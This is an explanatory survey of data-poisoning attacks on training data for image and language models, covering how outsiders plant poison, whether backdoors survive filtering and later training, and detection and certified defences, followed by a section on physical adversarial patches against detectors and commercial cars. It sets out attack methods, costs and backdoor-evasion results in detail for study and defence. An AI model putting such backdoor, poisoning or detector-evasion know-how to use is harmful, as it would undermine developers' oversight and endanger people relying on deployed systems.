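In most poisoning experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to place it where a developer will collect it, get it past the developer's filters, and hope that its effect survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Researchers have found cheap ways to place the poison. Filtering and rewriting can remove most crude poison, but false claims in ordinary prose often get through, and no existing method reliably finds every backdoor in a finished model.

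### Lapsed domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for an outsider to poison widely used datasets.

One attack exploits the way large datasets of captioned images are distributed. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, the maker often publishes only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Years may pass between the maker's visit to a site and the user's, and some owners let their domain names lapse in the meantime. Anyone can then buy the name and serve a different picture from the same address. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list several hundred million. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

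The researchers bought some of these domains, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The buyer of a domain can change a picture but not its caption, so they also tested on their own computers whether such poison would work. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, succeeded 60% of the time in making a newly trained model misclassify a chosen image as the attacker wanted.

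The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the program that made the snapshots went through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before the program reached it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from records of past edits that this could work for 6.5% of English articles and for as many as 25.3% in one other language. The estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its ability to block users, so a real attacker would probably manage less.

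After the researchers contacted them, the makers of six image datasets published a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check each picture against its hash. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

A hash check cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary change. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Site owners had probably just resized or recompressed most of the others. A user who insists on matching hashes would lose 62% of the available pictures. Some hashes stay the same after small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same hash as the original. No hash helps if the picture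 was already malicious when the dataset's maker first visited the site.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers undo in time from 50% to 90%.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, estimates how often a comment that a stranger leaves on one of these pages would end up in a training corpus. Three conditions have to hold:

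1. The page has a comment section. The researchers found one on 3.4% of 181,857 pages.
2. The program that converts the page to plain text keeps the comment. This happened 71.9% of the time.
3. The page passes the developer's filters, which 5.5% did. Of the pages that reached this stage, 28.8% satisfied rules about such things as length and repetition. A check for English text then passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder.

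The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 comments to survive would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages and ran the copies through the same tools that produced Dolma 3. They never posted on live sites.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts from people without an account, and some sites have spam protection that isn't visible in a stored copy. An attacker limited to the open forms would need about 820,000 attempts, if those pages pass the filters at the same rate as the others. But an attacker who skipped pages without comments would waste far fewer attempts. Commercial developers also use their own crawlers and filters, which may let through more or less of the poison.

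The target of 250 comes from an experiment by Souly's group, which used poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens to create a backdoor that made models output gibberish. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words. The 250 placements expected from 190,000 attempts would therefore contain far less poison than the documents in that experiment, and nobody has shown that they would produce a working backdoor.

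Graf's group also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback about which ones had survived the filters. This kind of search for weaknesses is what makes an attack more dangerous than errors that arise by chance, but here it did not significantly improve survival. The filters score whole pages, and a comment is a small part of a page, so better wording probably could not help much.

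Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they don't work as a way to poison training data. Of more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages, 92.9% were empty containers that a browser fills only when someone opens the page, and none contained a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser. Most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded document whose words never became part of the page's text. The little text that appeared came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers.

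Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can remove crude poison almost completely. When Graf's group rewrote poisoned pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of them. If a developer rewrote everything, getting 250 such pages into the corpus would take more than 15 million attempts. In another test, the poison paired a trigger with unsafe answers. The unsafe content survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, so a model could no longer learn to connect the two from most of the pages. Claims that one company or product is better than a rival survived in 65.3% of pages, because the rewriting model is supposed to preserve meaning and the harm in this kind of poison comes from its meaning.

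### What later training removes

Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make models prefer one company or product, then tested whether training on clean example replies removed the preference. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, pretraining raised the preference by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points at every model size. After training on clean replies, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 points, or about 40% of the effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept 0.9 and 2.6 points, less than 15% of the effect.

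The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted followed the opposite trend. With an ordinary string as the trigger, the success rate over 32 tries rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, even though all the later training was clean. With a rare string, it rose from 2.1% to only 10.5%. On a single try, the largest model's success rate was 50.9% with the ordinary string and 1.8% with the rare one. Rates also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string had rates between 24.4% and 83.5%.

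Clean training seems to have made the model act on this backdoor more often. Right after pretraining, the largest model carried out the action on 30.2% of prompts containing the ordinary string. After training on example replies, it did so on 92.0%, and two more stages of clean training barely changed that. The tests used a chat format that the model had not yet learned when pretraining ended, so it had probably already learned the association but acted on it less often.

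Both groups poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens in these comparisons, but their experiments differed in most other respects:

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters |
| Pretraining text | About 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models had more | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Planted behaviour | A preference between two names, with no trigger | One fixed action after a trigger |
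| Measure | How often the model found the favoured answer more probable | Share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
| Later training | Example replies | Example replies, comparisons of good and bad replies, and reinforcement learning |

Both results would fit the explanation that larger models learn more from each example. If so, clean replies may well weaken a planted preference more in a larger model but do little to a backdoor, because they never contain its trigger. Neither group tested this explanation. Part of the difference may also come from the measurements. Graf's group tested the pretrained models in the same format as the poison and the finished ones in a chat format, so some of the apparent loss could come from the change of format.

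Researchers could settle the question by planting the same preference, with and without a trigger, in models of several sizes from one family. They would need to give every model the same later training, and the same test before and after that training. If the triggered preference grew stronger with model size while the untriggered one weakened, the trigger would explain the conflict. If both changed in the same direction, the cause would more likely be the amount of pretraining text or the type of later training, and researchers could then vary those separately.

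### Filtering and records of origin

A developer would ideally remove poison before training, but this is hard because a backdoor may need very few documents. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into a crawl of a billion, and 250 are enough to create a backdoor. A filter then has to remove more than 97.5% of the poisoned documents to prevent it. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents, the developer loses about ten million of them.

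Existing filters can be much worse than that. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones in a set of mathematics problems, then tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions caught no poison. The best still missed most of it and had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of poison caught with the share of alarms that were correct. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that their poison survived eleven defences that filtered or rewrote fine-tuning data, though most of their datasets consisted entirely of poison. They recommend combining records of the data's origin with audits of the trained model.

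Provenance records show where data came from, when it was collected and who could have changed it. They let a developer treat sources differently without having to recognise the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing successive copies of a page to find comments that appeared between crawls. Separating out comments would block their own attack if developers then discarded them, but this would also remove a great deal of harmless conversation.

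A provenance record doesn't show whether the source was honest. A developer can at least compare an image's hash with that of the version the dataset's maker collected. But Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original version, no editor who could catch malicious changes, and no limit on how much a page may legitimately change. They suggest accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the developer would lose every pair that appears on only one.

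### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads an openly released model may have its parameters but not its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) benchmarks detection methods for this situation.

One detection method relies on language models memorising some of their training text. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has the suspect model produce text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's outputs and internal attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The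 scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context or vary in wording.

The scanner works only if the poison appears in the text the model generates, which may rarely happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the obsession. This tested the scanner's premise on one unusual backdoor, not the complete scanner.

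Another method looks for the trigger using only the model's parameters. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computed a statistic from the weights of small fine-tuned language models and used it to rank every token in the vocabulary. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method still worked in 10 of 12 cases after an attacker retrained the relevant layer on clean data to hide the backdoor. It failed on both models tested against an adaptive attack that added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, and the backdoors still worked every time.

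The penalty requires control over the training process, which someone who only posts poisoned text doesn't have. The failure is therefore more worrying for people who download models from strangers than for developers who train on web data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as two separate risks to coding agents in *Trained to betray*.

Developers can also limit what a backdoored model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with few permissions, screening their commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures can work even if nobody finds the trigger. They are less useful when the planted behaviour is a biased answer, because the model takes no forbidden action.

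### Voting among models trained on separate data

A certified defence against poisoning can work without identifying the poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k slices and train a separate classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice using only the example itself, so adding one example cannot move any of the others. All k classifiers vote on each input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

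An added or removed example changes one slice, so it can change at most one vote. The attacker does best by moving votes from the winning class to the runner-up, since each move narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against any combination of additions and removals up to

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The number t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not.

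Suppose 1,000 road-sign classifiers vote 620 to 300 for "stop" over "speed limit", with the other 80 votes spread among other signs. If 159 votes switch from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins by 461 to 459. If 160 switch, the result is a tie at 460. So adding or removing 159 examples cannot change the result, nor can 160 if ties favour "stop". Changing an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may fall into a different slice. The guarantee therefore covers only 79 altered examples.

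The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on its slice of the data, so it holds against adaptive attacks, including ones not yet invented. The guarantee covers one input at a time and is weaker when the vote on that input is closer.

On German road signs, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the classification of at least half of the test images against 20 additions to or removals from a training set of roughly 40,000 images. The figure was over 500 for handwritten digits, but nine for CIFAR-10. Dividing the training set into more slices allows more votes, but each model has less data to learn from, and on difficult tasks the models become inaccurate and disagree.

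Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured training and classification times on a larger collection of 1.28 million small images. Training need not be slower, since sixteen narrower networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network trained on everything. But classifying the 50,000 test images in small batches took 119 seconds instead of 15. They also found that the amount of data limits how many models a developer can use without losing accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) notes that the number of models also becomes a burden when the data is sliced very finely.

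These problems are far worse in language model pretraining. Souly's group trained its largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text among 1,000 models would leave each with 260 million tokens, enough at 20 tokens per parameter for a model of 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the original size. Even with 1,000 models, a vote of 620 to 300 would offer no guarantee against 250 added documents.

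Text generation is also harder to protect than classification. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that changing one token affects every token after it, so a guarantee for the tenth token means little if an attacker can change the second. Having models vote on whole answers avoids this, but models that agree on the substance may split their votes among slightly different wordings. If they vote on each token instead, every model has to finish the current token before any can start the next.

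Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to prevent particular harmful outputs, and tested it on a language model that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 slices and, for each slice, trained a small set of additional parameters on top of the same one-billion-parameter model. In the median test case, an attacker would have needed at least 249 changes to the examples to cause a wrong choice of tool. But on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel on many processors would restore the speed but require much more hardware.

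All 500 versions share the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Poison in the pretraining text could affect every version at once, and poisoned web pages are most likely to end up in that text.

Voting can still help when there is too much poison for the guarantee to hold. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of preferred and rejected replies, far more than any certificate could cover, and divided the dataset into 20 slices. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

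### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical detector can find certain backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The dishonest company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

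Let the classifier's two answers be +1 and −1. The company produces a backdoored classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, it can take any input x and quickly find a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

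A company that trains a classifier for a bank can add a backdoor that the bank cannot detect by submitting inputs and reading the answers. The method works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The altered classifier checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it reverses its answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. Someone who could read the classifier's code might still notice the signature check.

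The stronger result holds even if the bank inspects everything, including the parameters and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. The company uses the correct data and follows the correct algorithm, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers to contain a backdoor. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The researchers give a similar construction for a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

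These theorems assume a malicious trainer. Someone who poisons web pages cannot rewrite the model's code or choose its random numbers, and has to rely on the developer's training to create the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. The strong result also concerns models much simpler than today's language models. So the theorems rule out a universal test that could clear any model from an untrusted source, but they don't show that looking for poison is hopeless.

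The bank's other options are limited. It could demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers. It could train the model a little further, but the company can build the signature backdoor to survive that. Adding random noise to each application might disrupt the backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes can be.

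### Known incidents

There appear to be few publicly confirmed cases of poisoned training data changing a deployed model's behaviour. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought lapsed domains to poison image datasets. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had a new owner and served different pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

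Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on one open attempt to poison models, a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Its organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", but nobody has shown that the project has harmed a trained model. The faulty code has no rare trigger, so a few participating websites would probably have little effect against all the correct code in a corpus.

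A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false claim from a page retrieved seconds earlier, without any change to the model, so this error is not evidence of poisoned training data.

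The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, and outsiders can rarely inspect the data behind a commercial model. Even with an open dataset, the evidence may be gone. Nobody had saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so Carlini's group could compare the current images only with numerical summaries of the originals.

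## Physical adversarial patches and what limits them

An attacker can place a printed patch in view of a trained model's camera without changing the training data. Patches often work against models that the attacker can inspect. They have done much worse against cars on sale to the public. In a test of four commercial car models, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect. One difficulty is that the attacker controls the pattern but not the light, viewing angle or camera quality. A patch designed for one set of conditions can fail in another, much as a model can fail under a distribution shift.

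### Why printing is harder than changing pixels

In a digital attack, the model receives exactly the pixels that the attacker computed. A physical attack has more steps, which *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists as computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a camera and attacking the model with the captured image. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Cameras add noise, viewing the pattern at an angle compresses it, and a distant sign may fill only a small part of the image. Changes too faint for a person to notice are easily lost in printing or image capture.

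An attacker using a physical patch doesn't have to keep the changes small and can use as much contrast as the printer allows, as long as nobody removes the patch.

Early experiments gave conflicting evidence about whether physical attacks were practical. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed digitally altered pictures and photographed them with a phone from almost straight ahead, and the photographs could still fool a classifier. Later papers, including *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles* (2017), reported that such pictures often stopped working when the camera moved.

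### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the moving camera by including its movements in the search for a pattern. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered design x′ that maximises

E [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

Here x is the original design, such as the surface colouring of a toy turtle, and y_target is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Each transformation t turns a design into an image that the model might receive, for example by rotating the turtle, dimming the light and adding camera noise. T is the distribution from which the method draws these transformations. The first term is high when the model is confident in the wrong answer. The second term penalises visible change. In it, d measures how different the altered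 and original objects look after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. E averages the result over all the transformations.

The logarithm strongly favours patterns that never fail badly. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithms are about −2.31 and −0.51, so the second pattern scores higher.

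To find x′, the computer picks a batch of random transformations, calculates how each pixel of the design affects the average score, adjusts the design slightly, and repeats with new transformations. This also works for solid objects because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of the colors of points on the object's surface, plus a constant.

In the formula for R_attack, the maximum is inside the average because a digital attacker can tailor a separate change to each image. A physical attacker has to choose one pattern first, so the maximum is outside the average over the views that follow. This makes the attacker's task harder. It also means that T is a forecast of real conditions and can be wrong.

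For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues used these ranges, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| What varies | Range in the search |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | Any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Overall brightness | Multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0, then shifted by up to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, to allow for printing errors | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, then shifted by up to 0.15 |
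| Camera noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.1 |

They first tested the method in simulation on an ImageNet classifier. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time across 1,000 altered flat pictures, each tested under 1,000 random transformations. For 200 altered three-dimensional objects, the rate was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects.

The researchers then printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and identified it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and identified it correctly in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels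 were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

A wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change to the object, and the method is not guaranteed to work outside that range. The camera distances in the table vary by a factor of only 1.2, but a car that first detects a sign at 50 metres and last sees it at five has to recognise it over distances that vary by a factor of ten.

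### From eyeglass frames to hidden pedestrians

Before this method existed, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues designed patterned eyeglass frames in 2016 that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for a chosen person. They optimised the pattern over a set of photographs instead of simulated views, and used a colour map to allow for the printer's errors. The photographs were all taken from the front, so the attack did not have to work across large changes in angle.

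In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues used expectation over transformation to make a universal patch, a small picture that could make a classifier give a chosen answer when placed in almost any scene. If p is the patch and A(x, p, t) is scene x after the patch has been added under transformation t, the attacker maximises

E [ log P(y_target | A(x, p, t)) ], averaged over scenes x and transformations t

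An attacker does not need to hide an adversarial patch or know beforehand what else will be in the picture. Someone could download and print such a patch without understanding how it works.

In work published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread stop signs by attaching black and white stickers to them. Like Sharif's group, they used real photographs in the optimisation, which captures real conditions but requires many new pictures for each object.

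A car's camera captures a whole street, so the car needs an object detector, a model that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and gives each box a confidence score. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues designed a cardboard patch that could hide the person holding it from a detector. Such a patch has to lower the confidence of every box around the person below the detector's threshold.

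### Transfer between detectors

An attacker who cannot inspect the detector in a car or security camera has to optimise the patch on a surrogate model and hope it transfers. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN at once, two widely used detectors with different designs, so that it would exploit weaknesses they had in common.

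The researchers then tested the patch on a third detector, SSD, which they had not used to optimise it. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD scored 56.9 with a plain grey patch on each object and 32.1 with the optimised patch. The grey patch was needed as a control because covering part of an object makes it harder to detect even if the cover has no pattern.

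A previous patch, optimised on YOLOv5 alone, had already reduced SSD's score to 37.5, and the new method lowered it by about five points more. Little of this further drop came from the method's adjustable weighting of the two surrogates, since removing the adjustment changed SSD's score by only 0.1.

These scores come from digital tests in which software placed a patch at the centre of every detected object, scaled in proportion to it. Zhu and colleagues also put patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed ones on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. The photographs show that the patch can make detectors miss their targets, but the paper gives no success rate for the physical tests.

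Attacks have also come to target more parts of the detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that if a patch targets only the confidence score, other parts of the detector can compensate. Their patch also pushes bounding boxes away from the pedestrian and disrupts the final step, in which the detector discards boxes that overlap a more confident one.

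In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic simulation. They reconstructed street scenes in three dimensions from the cameras and laser scanners of real cars, then inserted walking pedestrians in patterned clothes. Parked cars and other objects could hide part of a pedestrian, and the lighting on the clothes matched the scene. Here, the person-hiding method of Thys and colleagues had an average success rate of only 23.45%, even though the attacker had full access to the detector. The rate ranged from 4.4% to 40.7%, depending on the combination of detector and street data.

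The newer attack optimises a whole outfit, including sleeves and trousers. It penalises patterns that hide a pedestrian well in one frame but not in the next, because a patch that works well on average can still fail in some frames. The attack reportedly also worked in physical tests with changing light and partial obstruction. It still targets only the detector, whereas a car combines results over time and may have other sensors.

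A vehicle or robot steered by a vision-language model might also be vulnerable to an ordinary sign with misleading words, like the labels in the tests by Jia's group. However, a classification error does not by itself show that the machine would act on it.

### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks on complete cars. They used four car models from model year 2023 or 2024, each with a driver-assistance system that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, they named five models without saying which four they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

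One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five combinations of car and sign. The researchers chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. The first came from Eykholt's group in 2018, and the others from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They optimised each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 tests in total.

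None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. In repeats of the original tests, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as reported, and the 2019 one did better, with a success rate of 84.5% instead of the reported 60.5%. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

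The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, running each test three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Without patches, the cars displayed the correct sign on every run.

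| Attack | Reported success on unfamiliar models | Tests on cars in which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and worked on all three runs. No attack hid a speed-limit sign from that car or any sign from the other three cars. The attack with the best record on research models never worked on these cars, even though its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

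The test shows that an attack's success against one commercial car does little to predict its success against another, but the 51.6% and 6.67% figures are not directly comparable. The original figures mostly measured how often a research model missed the sign in individual frames, while in the new test a car had to miss the sign for an entire approach. Three runs is also a small sample, since an attack that works on 60% of approaches would fail all three about 6% of the time.

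Wang and colleagues chose the slow speed for safety, but it probably helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour, so its camera had far more chances to read the sign than it would on an ordinary road.

They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition. The figure counts all sales by the five listed brands, including one they did not test, and assumes that a brand's other models behave like the one tested. It is better read as evidence that the cars were not obscure than as a measure of how many cars resist these attacks.

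### Cars that remember signs

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its location, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. To test for it, they displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. On every run, the three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections in successive frames, typically keeps an undetected object for at most three seconds.

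A memory of this kind changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To make the car register a false sign, it has to work only once. If an approach has m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ, independently of the others, then

probability of hiding a real sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

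probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

If a detector looks for signs ten times during an approach, and the results are independent, a patch that hides a sign 90% of the time hides it for the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A patch that fakes a sign only 10% of the time is almost twice as likely to achieve its purpose, because it has to work only once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

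Real frames are not independent, because glare or a badly printed colour may persist throughout an approach and neighbouring frames look much alike. If the hiding patch worked at all ten moments on 90% of approaches and at none on the rest, its overall success rate would be 90%. If the faking patch's rare successes were bunched in the same way, it would succeed on 10% of approaches. But failures can also be spread more evenly than chance would spread them. A hiding patch that always fails at exactly one distance out of ten works 90% of the time but never hides the sign for a whole approach.

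Distance matters in practice. Wang and colleagues tested the 2018 attack on the model it was designed for, measuring its success in five-metre bands. It hid a stop sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10.0% of frames between five and ten metres. The average across all six bands was 56.8%. This fell to 6.6% when the researchers accounted for the car's memory of signs, using several ordinary driving speeds and different assumptions about how quickly a car stores a sign. The same adjustment reduced the 2019 attack's figure from 87.1% to 45.1% and the 2022 attack's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

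Judged frame by frame against the model used to design it, the hiding version of the 2019 attack looked about three times as effective as the version that faked a sign. With memory included, faking was more effective, with a success rate of 87.6% against 45.1% for hiding. On models the attacker had not used, the rates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. These figures are calculated from outdoor measurements on research models. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars.

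Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks on the cars failed. All six stop sign attacks failed on the car without memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the surrogates for the attacks to transfer, or their makers may have trained them especially well on some signs. Outsiders cannot tell without access to the software.

A defender needs to detect a hidden sign only once during an approach, but has to reject a false one every time.

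### The knocked-over stop sign

Even an attack that works may not be worth the trouble. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of a different sign. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also works from every angle and in every light, and does not need to transfer to the car's software. Most of the optimised patches tested on commercial cars did nothing, which strengthens this objection.

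Wind knocks stop signs over, and some junctions that should have one don't. Gilmer and colleagues therefore argue that a self-driving car needs a control system that can cope with a missing stop sign, whatever the cause. Such a system would also limit the damage from a successful patch.

Other proposed attacks are also less useful than methods that work against both people and software. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could design a number plate that fools the camera's software, but a person may review the photograph. Fake mud or a retractable cover would defeat both the software and the reviewer. Someone trying to enter a guarded building as another person would do better with a convincing prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the face-recognition system.

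A patch can be harder to notice than a fallen stop sign, or easier to deny. Drivers will soon report a fallen sign, while a few stickers may look like ordinary vandalism and stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can offer better deniability and last longer. Ji and colleagues designed patches to be less noticeable by matching the surrounding colours and covering only the edge of a sign, because drivers look mainly at the centre. They report a best success rate above 90%, but on sign classifiers rather than complete cars. Confining a patch to the edge also keeps it out of the area where it could do most damage.

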